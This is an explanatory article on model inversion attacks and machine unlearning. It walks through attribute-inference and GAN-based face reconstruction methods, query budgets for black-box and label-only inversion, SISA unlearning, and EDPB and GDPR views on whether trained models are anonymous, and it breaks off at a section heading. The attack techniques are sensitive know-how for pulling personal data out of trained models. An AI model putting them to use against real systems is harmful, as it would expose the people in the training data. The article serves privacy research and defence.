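# Model inversion attacks, machine unlearning and the OWASP category ML03

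## Why a trained model can keep data its owner has deleted

A model inversion attack uses a trained machine learning model to infer or reconstruct the data it was trained on. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen data from a trained model. Both are relevant whenever a person asks an organisation to delete personal records that it has already used to train a model. Deleting a row from a database is quick, but it doesn't change the model, which is a separate file.

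### What a model holds

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A face recogniser, for example, takes a photograph and identifies which of a thousand employees it shows. A classifier contains a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a neural network, most of these are weights, which set how much one unit's output counts in the next. Training is the search for good parameter values. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure, which starts with random weights. The training program takes an example, compares the model's prediction with the correct label and computes a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right class. The loss is about 0.1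 for a confident correct answer (*p* = 0.9) and about 4.6 for a confident mistake (*p* = 0.01).

The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next example or small batch. The finished classifier usually returns a confidence score for each class, not just a label.

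In this procedure, each photograph slightly adjusts the model's parameters but is never copied into the model. Each later adjustment starts from the parameters left by the earlier ones, so nobody can simply remove one photograph's contribution. Bourtoule and colleagues add that there is no efficient way to measure a single example's effect on a deep network's parameters, and that the examples are used in random order, so a second run on the same data produces different parameters.

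Whether a model keeps anything specific to one record depends a good deal on how many similar records were in its training data. Suppose an employer fits a model, far simpler than any neural network, that predicts salary from job title. It has one parameter *w* for each title and the loss (*w* − *y*)², where *y* is the actual salary. Two hundred nurses share a title. Their parameter settles at their average salary, and a nurse who earns €10,000 more than all the others raises it by €50. The firm has only one helicopter pilot, who earns €94,000. The gradient for the pilot's parameter is 2(*w* − 94,000), which is zero only when *w* equals that salary. If each training step is a tenth of the gradient, it closes a fifth of the gap, and thirty steps from zero bring *w* to within about €120 of the salary. Deleting the pilot's row from the payroll database does not change the parameter, so anyone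 who queries the model for a helicopter pilot's salary will still get roughly what the pilot earns.

This is called memorisation. The model has kept something peculiar to one training record, rather than a pattern that many records share. A deep network has so many parameters that it can fit an unusual record closely, even though no single parameter holds the pilot's job title. Whether it has done so in a given case has to be tested. Bourtoule and colleagues assumed, citing earlier work, that models "potentially memorize" their training data. An attack that recovers a record is better evidence of memorisation.

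### What it means to forget

*A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) calls the training data that someone wants removed the forget set, and the rest the retain set. A model trained only on the retain set is the retrained reference, and unlearning aims to make the original model indistinguishable from it.

The strict version of this aim is exact unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues define it through distributions, because training is random. Imagine all the models that could come out if a provider trained on the full data and then unlearned one record, each with its probability. Imagine likewise all the models that could come out if the provider had never had the record. Unlearning succeeds when the two distributions are identical. The detour through distributions is necessary: two runs on the same data give different parameters, so a difference in parameters proves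 nothing, and runs on different data can in principle give the same ones. It follows that exact forgetting is a property of the procedure. Nobody can read it off the resulting file, and the evidence that Bourtoule and colleagues offer to a user is accordingly a training algorithm, correctly carried out. (The definition also concerns the new model taken alone, not what a comparison with the old one might reveal.)

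Retraining from scratch on the retain set meets the definition but requires a full training run. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which gives the same guarantee with less computation. The provider splits the data into shards, with each record in only one shard, and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between the models. To make a prediction, the provider combines the models' outputs by vote. Within a shard, the provider adds the data slice by slice and saves the parameters before adding each new slice. Deleting a record then affects only one model, and the provider can restart its training from the last state saved before the record was added.

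For a single request, splitting the data into *S* shards and *R* slices can make retraining up to *S*(*R* + 1)/2 times faster, or 510 times for 20 shards and 50 slices. With that same split, Bourtoule and colleagues report speed-ups over full retraining of only 4.63 times for 8 requests on Purchase, a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Much of the drop comes from requests falling in different shards. Eight records scattered at random over 20 shards land in about seven of them, and eighteen land in about twelve, so most of the benefit of splitting is lost.

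Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on those two tasks. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, the speed-up was only 1.36 times for 39 requests, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Bourtoule and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to each shard's model getting few examples per class. Starting from a model already trained on other data cut the loss to about two points. This solution is slightly awkward, because they criticize a rival method for relying on pretraining data that carry no deletion guarantee.

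SISA also has to be in place before training begins, so it can't help an organisation that already has an ordinary model in service. Approximate unlearning edits an existing model instead. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) describes several families of method. Some use influence functions to estimate how the parameters would have differed without the forget set, then shift them by that amount. Others use the gradients from training to reverse the forget set's updates. In distillation, a new "student" model copies the original's behaviour except for what it is supposed to forget. These methods take less computation than retraining, but they generally don't guarantee that the result matches the retrained reference. A few certified methods prove a probabilistic bound on the difference, usually by adding noise, but Bourtoule and colleagues found the one they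 examined effective only for simple models. With uncertified methods, the developer has to test how well the model has forgotten the data.

One common test is the forgetting rate, which Shafi K. P. and colleagues give as one minus the ratio of the model's accuracy on the forget set after unlearning to its accuracy before. If accuracy drops from 98% to 49%, the rate is 0.5. Whether a higher rate means better forgetting depends on the forget set, because the unlearned model should behave like a reference model retrained without that data. If the forget set is one of fifty photographs of an employee, the reference will very probably still recognise her in it, because it was trained on the other forty-nine. An unlearned model that fails on that photograph behaves unlike a model that never saw it, so it has not forgotten the photograph in the required sense. If the forget set is all fifty photographs,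 the reference has no class for her, so a high forgetting rate is expected.

Shafi K. P. and colleagues point out that in face recognition each face is its own class, so a user who leaves the service and wants her facial data deleted is asking for the removal of a class. If her photographs are in every shard, every shard needs retraining, and sharding loses its advantage unless the provider arranged the data with such requests in mind. In *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), removing a class from the ordinary image network likewise meant retraining all of it. The experiments then used SISA-style partitions to confine the work to parts of the model.

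### What an attacker can see

How much of a deleted record someone can recover depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the parameters, as anyone does who downloads a published model, and can compute gradients from them. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the confidence scores that come back, such as 0.93 for employee 212 and 0.04 for employee 40. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the answer "employee 212", without the scores. The salary model reveals the pilot's salary even to someone who can only query it, because its prediction for that job title is the parameter. A neural network seldom reveals a record this directly, so the kind of access matters a great deal.

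### Why the law cares

Much of the pressure to make models unlearn data comes from European data protection law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right to have a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process their data) erase their personal data "without undue delay". At least one of six grounds must apply, such as that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal ground for the processing exists, or that the controller processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. The article does not mention models or training, so whether a deletion request covers a trained model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

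In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose main role is to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe, whether a model trained on personal data can be considered anonymous. The Board replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It wrote that training data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, in a different form from the original records but still recoverable. A model trained on personal data is therefore not always anonymous, and national authorities should assess each model case by case.

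A model must meet two conditions to count as anonymous. It must be insignificantly likely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, and insignificantly likely that anyone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold for each of those people, taking into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or somebody else. The first condition corresponds roughly to white-box access, and the second to black-box and label-only access. The Board notes that measures on a model's outputs may make queries safer without reducing the risk from someone who has the model itself.

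The EDPB does not require controllers to test against any particular attack. It wrote that testing "could include, among others", attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction attacks. Membership inference means deciding whether a record one already holds was in the training data, and attribute inference means filling in an unknown field of a person's record. Regurgitation is the EDPB's word for generated output that directly relates to training data. These tests belong to a list of elements that the EDPB calls non-prescriptive and non-exhaustive, and it adds that the presence or absence of any one element is not conclusive by itself. It also cautions that withstanding a known attack shows resistance to that attack only. Authorities may expect more of a public model, which unknown people can attack with unknown methods,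 than of one that only employees can reach.

The Opinion mentions unlearning only briefly, as part of a voluntary safeguard. People could report that a model has memorised or regurgitated their data, and the controller could then assess unlearning techniques. Where a controller processed data unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase part of the dataset or, in some circumstances, the whole dataset or the model itself, and may consider whether retraining would remedy the violation. The Opinion therefore imposes no general duty to unlearn, but it gives controllers a strong incentive to show that a model no longer yields a deleted person's data, because the Board explicitly says that merely asserting anonymity is not enough.

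The meaning of "anonymous" is also being revised. In July 2026 the Board adopted a draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), to update the 2014 text on which the Opinion relied. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain*. Under the draft, the same information can be anonymous for one party and personal data for another, depending on what each could reasonably do with it, and the parties to consider may include rogue employees and cybercriminals. If authorities apply this reasoning to models, whether a model is anonymous will depend on the access each party has. A model might be anonymous for a customer who sees only labels and personal data for an engineer who holds the weights. A saved copy of the old model could also count as additional information that makes somebody identifiable.

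Legislators are also working on changes to the GDPR. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that on 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU agreed a position that would keep the current definition of personal data and add an article on pseudonymised data. The proposal is not yet law, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

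### The question after deletion

In a footnote on model inversion and membership inference, the EDPB cites the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. One of these lists, the Machine Learning Security Top 10, includes model inversion as ML03:2023.

Regulators and security engineers thus both need to know what an attacker can still learn about a forget set after a provider has unlearned it, and with what access. The attacker might learn that a certain record was in the set, the value of an unknown field in that record, what a typical member of its class looks like, or the record itself. The attacker might have access to parameters, scores or labels, and to either the new model alone or the old one as well. When the attacker has only the new model, the fair comparison is with the retrained reference,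 a model that never saw the forget set. If that model would have revealed just as much, the leak still matters to the person concerned, but it is not a failure of unlearning.

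## What counts as model inversion

In model inversion, an attacker works backwards from a model's output, such as a name, to an input that would explain it, such as a photograph. The term dates from 2014, and people still mostly use it to mean the kinds of attack in two early studies by overlapping teams. One study inferred a missing field in a patient's record, and the other reconstructed a face.

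### A genotype from a dose

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can lead to a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding. Part of the variation is genetic, so researchers have built models that predict a patient's dose from age, height, weight, race, other medicines and the variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Researchers often publish these models but keep the patient records private. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, asked whether someone with such a model could use it to work out a patient's genetic variants.

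The experiment used the records of an international consortium, collected at 21 sites in nine countries, as a stand-in for a private dataset. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. It was fitted to 2,644 patients, and another 853 were kept for comparison. The attacker can only query the model, but knows the patient's eventual stable dose and either some basic demographic facts or everything in the record except the genes. The attacker also has two kinds of statistics that studies commonly publish: how often each value of each field occurs, and how large the model's errors usually are.

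The attacker fills in the unknown fields with every possible combination of values. For each completed record *x*, the model returns a predicted dose *f*(*x*), and the attacker computes a weight:

weight(*x*) = Pr(actual dose | *f*(*x*)) × *p*₁(*x*₁) × *p*₂(*x*₂) × …

The first factor is large when the prediction is close to the patient's actual dose. The other factors are the frequencies of the field values. The attacker then adds the weights of all records that share a genotype and picks the genotype with the largest total.

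Suppose an attacker lacks only the patient's VKORC1 genotype, and that its three variants have frequencies of 36%, 34% and 30% (all numbers here are invented). For this patient, the model predicts 42 mg a week with the first variant, 32 mg with the second and 22 mg with the third, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg. The patient takes 24 mg a week. An attacker who knew only the frequencies would guess the first variant. An attacker who also used the model and the dose would put the probabilities at about 12%, 40% and 48%, and would guess the third.

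Multiplying the frequencies treats the fields as independent, though they may not be. Fredrikson and colleagues show that the method gives the fewest expected errors for an attacker who knows nothing about how the fields are related, but concede that it can do badly when those relations matter.

In the experiment, always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype was right 36% of the time, while the attack was right up to 58% of the time. A regression trained directly to predict the genotype did only about five percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the directly trained model beat the 75% baseline, so the risk differed greatly between two genes in the same record.

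### A face from a name

Trying every possible value is infeasible for a photograph. The face images in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) have about 10,304 pixels, each with a brightness anywhere between 0 and 1. The paper's attack therefore uses gradient descent, as training does, but it adjusts the photograph instead of the model's parameters.

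The attacker starts with a label, such as a person's name, and an image in which every pixel is zero. The attack then lowers the cost

*c*(*x*) = 1 − *f*ₙₐₘₑ(*x*)

where *f*ₙₐₘₑ(*x*) is the model's confidence that image *x* shows the named person. Each step changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this confidence, for at most 5,000 steps.

The data were ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people, with seven per person used for training and three held back. The team attacked three recognisers. The simplest, softmax regression, has no hidden layers, so it has just one weight per pixel for each person. The others were neural networks with one and two hidden layers. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw each reconstruction beside five photographs and either picked the person they thought it showed or answered that none matched.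 The five photographs included the right person in 80% of the trials.

With softmax regression, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and when the person was present they picked the right face up to 87% of the time. Skilled workers came close to 95%. Guessing at random among the six answers would give just under 20%. The two networks produced blurrier faces, but workers still matched them at least twice as often as chance. In this experiment the more accurate models were harder to invert, as the networks had error rates of 4.2% and 3.3%, against 7.5% for softmax regression.

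The attack was much faster with access to the model's parameters, taking 1.4 seconds on average for softmax regression and between 11 and 22 minutes for the neural networks. An attacker who sees only confidence scores has to estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly and querying the model again, which takes about two queries per pixel per step. This took about a minute for softmax regression, but the team estimated that recovering a single face from either network would take 50 to 80 days. Later attacks, such as the one in *The Secret Revealer* (2020), use generative models to invert deep networks far more successfully.

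### Neighbouring attacks

The warfarin attack is attribute inference, while the face attack produces a class representative, an input typical of everything the model assigns to one label. Writers disagree on which of these to call model inversion. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) treats "attribute inference" and "model inversion" as two names for one attack. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) describes inversion as inferring sensitive attributes, and lists class representatives separately as a generalisation of it. *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography*, a university reading list by Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang (2022), puts the warfarin study under "Membership Attacks".

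Both studies fit a definition of model inversion as using a trained model's outputs or parameters to infer or reconstruct inputs that are in its training data or typical of it. Several other attacks are similar but differ in what the attacker needs and gets.

| Attack | What the attacker already knows | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion by attribute inference | A person's other fields, often including the true value of what the model predicts | Queries, sometimes parameters | The likely value of the missing field |
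| Inversion of a class | A class label, such as a name | Confidence scores or parameters | An input typical of the class |
| Membership inference | A complete record | Scores, sometimes only labels | Whether that record was in the training data |
| Data reconstruction | The kind of data involved, sometimes other training records | Usually parameters, or the outputs of one or more models | An individual training record |
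| Training-data extraction | A prompt, such as the opening words of a text | Queries to a generative model | Text or images the model has memorised |
| Gradient inversion | The model, and how a record changed or would change it | Gradients or parameters | The record behind the change |
| Model theft | The format of the inputs | Queries | A working copy of the model |

Data reconstruction overlaps with inversion. When it starts from a trained model, it is the most exact result inversion could produce, because the output is a real record rather than an approximation. Training-data extraction can also yield a real record, but the generative model produces it as ordinary output, so the attacker does not need to search for an input.

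Membership inference is easier to distinguish from model inversion, because it only gives a yes or no answer. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained "shadow" models to imitate the target, and knew exactly which records each shadow model had been trained on. They then trained a classifier to predict from a model's scores whether a given record was in its training data. Against models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's. Membership alone can be revealing. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have the disease.

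Model theft targets the model rather than its training data, but it can be a first step towards getting that data. Shokri and colleagues mention kernel logistic regression, a type of classifier that keeps a small fraction of its training records among its parameters, so anyone who copies the parameters also gets those records. If a stolen model doesn't store records this way, the thief would still have to invert it, but would have white-box access to the copy.

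### One person, many people and strangers

Whether a class representative exposes anyone depends on what the class contains. In a face recogniser, each class is one person, so an image typical of the class looks like that person. Shokri and colleagues tried the same method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. None of the ten resulting images showed a recognisable object. The best, for trucks, vaguely resembled an average of all the trucks. This was also model inversion, but it disclosed nothing about any individual photograph. A better algorithm might produce a convincing cat, but it would not be a particular cat from the training data unless the model had memorised one.

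The same is true of a class made up of many people. If an entry system has a single class for all 300 members of staff, inverting it would give something like a blurred average of their faces, which fits the definition of inversion but wouldn't let anyone pick out an employee. The average reveals more as the group shrinks. With two people it would be a blend of both, and with only one photograph it might come close to the photograph itself. The lone helicopter pilot in the salary model is the extreme case, because the group has only one member.

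Even when a class is one person, model inversion can produce a good likeness without recovering a training record. The Mechanical Turk workers successfully matched the reconstructions to photographs that the team had held back from training. This shows that the images resembled the right people, but not that any image reproduced a training photograph. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what an employee looks like, but it matters for unlearning, because after one of her photographs is removed, the others still define the class.

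The hardest case to classify is a correct guess about someone who was not in the training data. An attacker can run the warfarin attack on any patient whose dose and demographic details are known. Fredrikson and colleagues ran it on 853 patients kept out of training, and for VKORC1 it was only three percentage points less accurate than for patients in the training set. The calculation is identical in both cases, so it would be odd to call only one of them inversion. But the model can't have leaked the records of the patients outside the training set, because it never contained them.

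### Is a correct inference a leak?

Frank McSherry, a computer scientist who helped to invent differential privacy, objected to the warfarin study on these grounds in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*, and Shokri and colleagues restate his argument. The model captures a scientific fact, a relation between genes and dose that holds for patients in general. Anyone who knows this relation and a person's dose can infer something about that person's genes, whether or not the person gave data to the consortium. A successful inference is therefore not evidence that the model has leaked anyone's record.

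A stricter standard, which statisticians call the Dalenius desideratum, would require that a model reveal nothing about a person beyond what was known without it. Shokri and colleagues point out that no useful model can meet this standard, because a model is useful only if its users can learn something from it about people it wasn't trained on.

The study's results mostly support McSherry. The attack beat guessing by up to 22 points for patients in the training data and by roughly 19 for patients outside it. Fredrikson and colleagues also tested models trained with differential privacy, which puts a bound, written epsilon, on how much one record can change the probability of any released result. When the regression was trained with an epsilon of 1 or less, the attack predicted VKORC1 no better for patients in the training data than for the rest. Its accuracy also fell for both groups, to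 about five points above the baseline at an epsilon of 1, presumably because the noise had obscured the relation between genes and dose as well. The protection that weakened the attack also made the models worse at dosing. In simulated trials with an epsilon of 5 or less, the risk of death and other bad outcomes rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk with ordinary fixed starting doses.

McSherry's argument does not explain the remaining gap of about three points between patients inside and outside the training data. The gap is small, but it persisted when the team split the data in 100 different ways. Shokri and colleagues answer that an attacker can't observe it without already knowing who was in the training data. That is a good reason not to use inversion as a membership test, but people who contributed their data are still slightly more exposed than people who did not.

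The gap is far larger in other models. The 2015 paper also includes attacks on decision trees, models that sort people by a series of questions. One tree was trained on a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. The service hosting the tree published the number of respondents on each branch. Suppose a respondent's known answers fit only two branches, one with nine people who admitted cheating and one with a single person who did not. A guess that this respondent admitted cheating has a nine in ten chance of being right. The same ten answers are much weaker evidence about someone who did not take the survey.

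Using these counts, Fredrikson and colleagues identified 21.1% of the respondents who had admitted cheating, with no false positives. With queries alone, they identified the same share, but about one in seven identifications was wrong. On a larger survey about marriage, which asked about pornographic films, the counts again produced no false positives but exposed only 0.7% of those who had said yes. When the team trained trees on half of each dataset, the attack was much less precise for people in the other half, so the inference can't rest on a general fact about the population.

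A successful inversion attack doesn't prove that a record has leaked. To establish that, one has to compare how well the attack works on people in the training data with how well it works on similar people outside it. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) makes this distinction in its test. Its attack targeted synthetic datasets, which are artificial records that imitate real ones, and recovered secret attributes of individuals that could not have been inferred from knowledge of the population.

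### What deletion can't remove

The comparison also shows a limit of unlearning. Suppose one of the 2,644 warfarin patients asks the consortium to delete her record, and the consortium retrains the model on the other 2,643. This is exact unlearning, the most complete kind. Unless her record was very unusual, the coefficients barely change. An attacker who knows her dose and age will make nearly the same calculation as before and probably reach the same conclusion about her genes.

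Deleting a patient's record puts her in the position of someone who was never in the training data. For VKORC1, that can on average remove only about three points of the attack's 22-point advantage over guessing. The other 19 points come from patterns in the remaining patients' data that apply to anyone with her dose. Deletion could do much more for the steak survey's respondents, because their exposure depended largely on being in the data.

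Population inference can still cause harm. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* points out that inferring a person's attribute can put them at concrete risk, even though it is often hard to establish that individual privacy was breached. An insurer who charges a patient more because of her probable genotype harms her equally whether the guess came from her own record or from other people's. Wrong guesses can also do harm, and at 58% accuracy the attack is wrong about two patients in five.

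The remedy is different, though. Both of the EDPB's conditions for an anonymous model concern the people whose data went into training, so a correct guess about anyone else wouldn't show that a model fails them. Unlearning a patient's record also does little to stop others from inferring her genes. She would need limits on who may query the model, or on what an insurer may do with the answer. Fredrikson and colleagues similarly conclude that where privacy and usefulness are fundamentally at odds, no way of releasing a model will protect both, and restricting access may be the best answer.

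## How inversion attacks reconstruct inputs

To invert an image classifier, an attacker searches for an image that the model confidently assigns to a chosen label. Most recent attacks share one general step, which Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write as a sum of two terms. In slightly simpler notation, the attacker looks for the image *x* that minimises

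−log *p*ᵧ(*x*) + *λR*(*x*)

where *p*ᵧ(*x*) is the model's confidence that *x* belongs to class *y*. The first term is the cross-entropy loss from training. *R*(*x*) is a penalty for images that don't look like plausible photographs, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. The 2015 face attack used a cost much like the first term alone. That was enough for a recogniser with no hidden layers, but it fails badly on a deep network.

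### Why searching over pixels gives noise

A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and the first term depends on them only through the model's confidence. A deep network assigns high confidence to an enormous number of images, nearly all of which look like static to a person. The first term does not steer gradient descent towards the few that look like a face.

Suppose, as an invented example, that moving one of the image's 12,288 numbers from its minimum to its maximum changes the score for "employee 212" by 0.05 on average, raising it for some numbers and lowering it for others. An attacker who shifts every number by just 1% of its range, each in the direction that raises the score, adds 12,288 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 6, to the score. Because confidence depends exponentially on the scores, the odds of "employee 212" rise more than 400-fold, though nobody would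 notice the change in the picture. The easiest way to raise the confidence is therefore to spread a faint pattern over the whole image. Researchers call an input that fools a model this way an adversarial example.

*The Secret Revealer* tested the 2015 algorithm on three deep face recognition networks, each trained on images of 1,000 celebrities. The reconstructions were meaningless patterns, though the attacked networks still classified them as the targeted people. When a separate classifier was trained to identify the same celebrities, its top prediction was wrong for every reconstruction.

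### A generator as the prior

*The Secret Revealer* addresses this problem with generative model inversion (GMI), which searches only among images that look like faces. The attacker first collects public photographs, which need no labels and need not show anyone in the private training set. The attacker then uses them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which has two parts. The generator *G* turns a short list of random numbers, the code *z*, into an image. The discriminator *D* scores how real an image looks. Training sets the two against each other until *G*'s output resembles the public photographs. GMI also rewards *G* for images that produce different responses in the target network, because those responses could not guide the search if they were the same for every face.

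The attacker then looks for the code that minimises

−*D*(*G*(*z*)) − 100 log *p*ᵧ(*G*(*z*))

At each step, the attacker generates the image *G*(*z*), passes it through the target network, and uses the gradient through both networks to update *z*. The attacker runs this for 1,500 steps from each of five random codes and keeps the result with the lowest classification loss. Because *G* produces mostly faces, the updates raise the target network's confidence mainly by changing the features that distinguish one face from another.

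With this attack, the separate classifier ranked the right person first for 28%, 44% and 46% of reconstructions from the three networks, and in its top five for 53%, 72% and 76%. A control that produced realistic faces from public data alone scored zero, so the identities must have come from the target networks. When the attacker also had the person's photograph with the centre of the face masked out, the control reached 34% and GMI reached between 78% and 82%, so part of GMI's success here came from what the mask left visible.

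The quality of the prior depends on the public photographs. Shrinking the public collection tenfold lowered the attack's accuracy by at most seven percentage points. Replacing it with a different collection, in which more people wore sunglasses, lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. Aligning and cropping the faces recovered roughly half to two thirds of that loss.

*The Secret Revealer* also proves that the more a model's predictions depend on a sensitive feature, the more an ideal attacker can learn about that feature. In the 2015 experiment, however, the more accurate recognisers were harder to invert. The two results are compatible if the 2015 attack was limited by its search method. Once a generator restricts the search to faces, a recogniser that has learned more about each face would also reveal more about it.

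### From GMI to the attacks of 2026

GMI trains its generator mainly to produce realistic faces. KEDMI, the attack introduced in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues, 2020), makes more use of the target model during training. Its discriminator must also reproduce the target's soft labels, its full list of confidences for an image, so the GAN learns which features of public faces matter to that particular model. KEDMI also searches for a distribution of codes for each person instead of a single code. Chen and colleagues reported a success rate 150% higher than that of the best earlier attack. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) also sought varied images of each class. They derived an objective that rewards both diversity and accuracy, and applied it to chest X-rays as well as faces.

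Tailoring a GAN to each target takes time and limits the resolution. *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022) replaced the tailored GAN with a single generator that works against many targets. According to *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), which used the same attack, the generator is a ready-made StyleGAN 2 that produces faces 1,024 pixels square. The attack samples many codes and optimises them, then makes slightly altered versions of each resulting image and averages the target's confidence over them. It keeps only the images with the highest average, which tends to remove patterns that depend on exact pixel positions and leave faces.

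*Plug & Play Attacks* also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the Poincaré loss to keep the gradient from vanishing. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target class's score is *p* − 1, where *p* is the model's confidence in that class. At a confidence of 0.5 the gradient is −0.5, but at 0.999 it is only −0.001, so the search nearly stops once confidence is high, even if the face is still a poor likeness.

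Ho and colleagues describe three later attacks that changed other parts of the method. LOMMA introduced a loss based on the class's raw score and used additional models to avoid overfitting to the target, PLG-MI gave each class its own region of the generator's codes, and IF-GMI optimised the generator's intermediate layers as well as its input. *DiffMI* (2025) replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, and needed no training for each target. It attacks face recognition systems that compare faces by numerical descriptions called embeddings, without a fixed list of people. *DiffMI* reports results close to those of attacks that do train for their target.

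*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) explains geometrically why generators help. The images that *G* can produce form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. A search over codes can move only along this surface, so it discards any part of the gradient that points off the surface, including most of the noise. Models are easier to invert when more of their gradient lies along the surface.

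Simple changes could still improve the attacks in October 2026. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, made the initial steps of the Plug & Play attack ten times larger and replaced its loss. One replacement was cross-entropy with slightly negative weights on the wrong classes. Its gradient for the target class is about *p* − 1.05, where *p* is the model's probability for that class, so the gradient's size never falls much below 0.05. Against an ordinary network trained on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 people, the measured success rate rose from 82.3% to 96.9%. On CelebA, with 1,000 people, it rose from 45.9% to 69.5%. Some models trained to resist inversion lost most of their apparent protection. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker chose poor settings.

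### Inversion without memorisation

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) shows in two experiments that a good reconstruction of someone's face does not necessarily mean the model has memorised her photographs.

Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training photographs, so that a network could fit them only by memorising each photograph separately. The network fitted 99.6% of them, yet the Plug & Play attack recovered nothing useful. Each shuffled label covered photographs of many different people, so there was no common face for the attack to find. An attack that looks for individual records might still succeed.

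In the other experiment, Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training photograph and trained a network on what was left. The attack still succeeded for 59.2% of its reconstructions, against 63.4% for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete photographs. The network could not have stored the deleted pixels. It had learned enough from the rest to recognise each person, and the generator, which had learned what faces look like, supplied the missing detail. A convincing reconstruction can therefore contain much detail that was never in the model.

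### Attacking through queries

All the GAN attacks described so far use gradients, and computing these normally requires the model's parameters. An attacker who sees only confidence scores can estimate gradients through queries, as in the 2015 attack, but doing so pixel by pixel would take about 103 million queries for a full run of 5,000 steps on one face. With a generator, the same approach takes far fewer queries because the attacker varies only the generator's input code. With a code of 512 numbers and 50 steps, it would take about 51,000 queries for each candidate image.

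This method fails with label-only access because a tiny change to the image almost never changes the label. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) describes an attack that takes larger steps. The attacker starts from a code whose image the target already labels as the right person, tries codes on a sphere around it, and moves away from those that produce a different label. When every code tried on the sphere produces the right label, the attacker enlarges the sphere. The search ends deep inside the region of codes that the target assigns to that person, where the images tend to be most typical. Each trial code requires one query, so 32 trials per step over 1,000 steps, for example, would take 32,000 queries.

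*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* reports results comparable to those of the best white-box attacks of the time, and far better than those of an earlier attack that had access to the scores. An attacker with scores can always ignore them and use only the labels, so the earlier attack must have made poor use of its access.

Other attackers query the target only at the start, to build a substitute for it. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023), the attacker uses the target's labels to train surrogate models and then runs white-box attacks on the surrogates. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) trains a diffusion model to generate images for a given label. An attacker who uses the target to label 30,000 images makes 30,000 queries, or 30 per person for a model with 1,000 people, and the later search needs no more. The labels will be unevenly distributed,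 though, because some employees will match many public faces and others hardly any. *From Head to Tail* (2025) applies long-tailed learning, a set of methods for such uneven data, to make black-box inversion more efficient.

The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) concludes that reconstruction quality depends on the strength of the generator and how much the model's interface reveals. Hiding confidence scores slows the attacker but does not prevent inversion, because some attacks need only the predicted labels. Query limits are more effective against searches that need tens of thousands of queries per person than against a surrogate model that the attacker can reuse for everyone.

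### Recovering training images from the parameters

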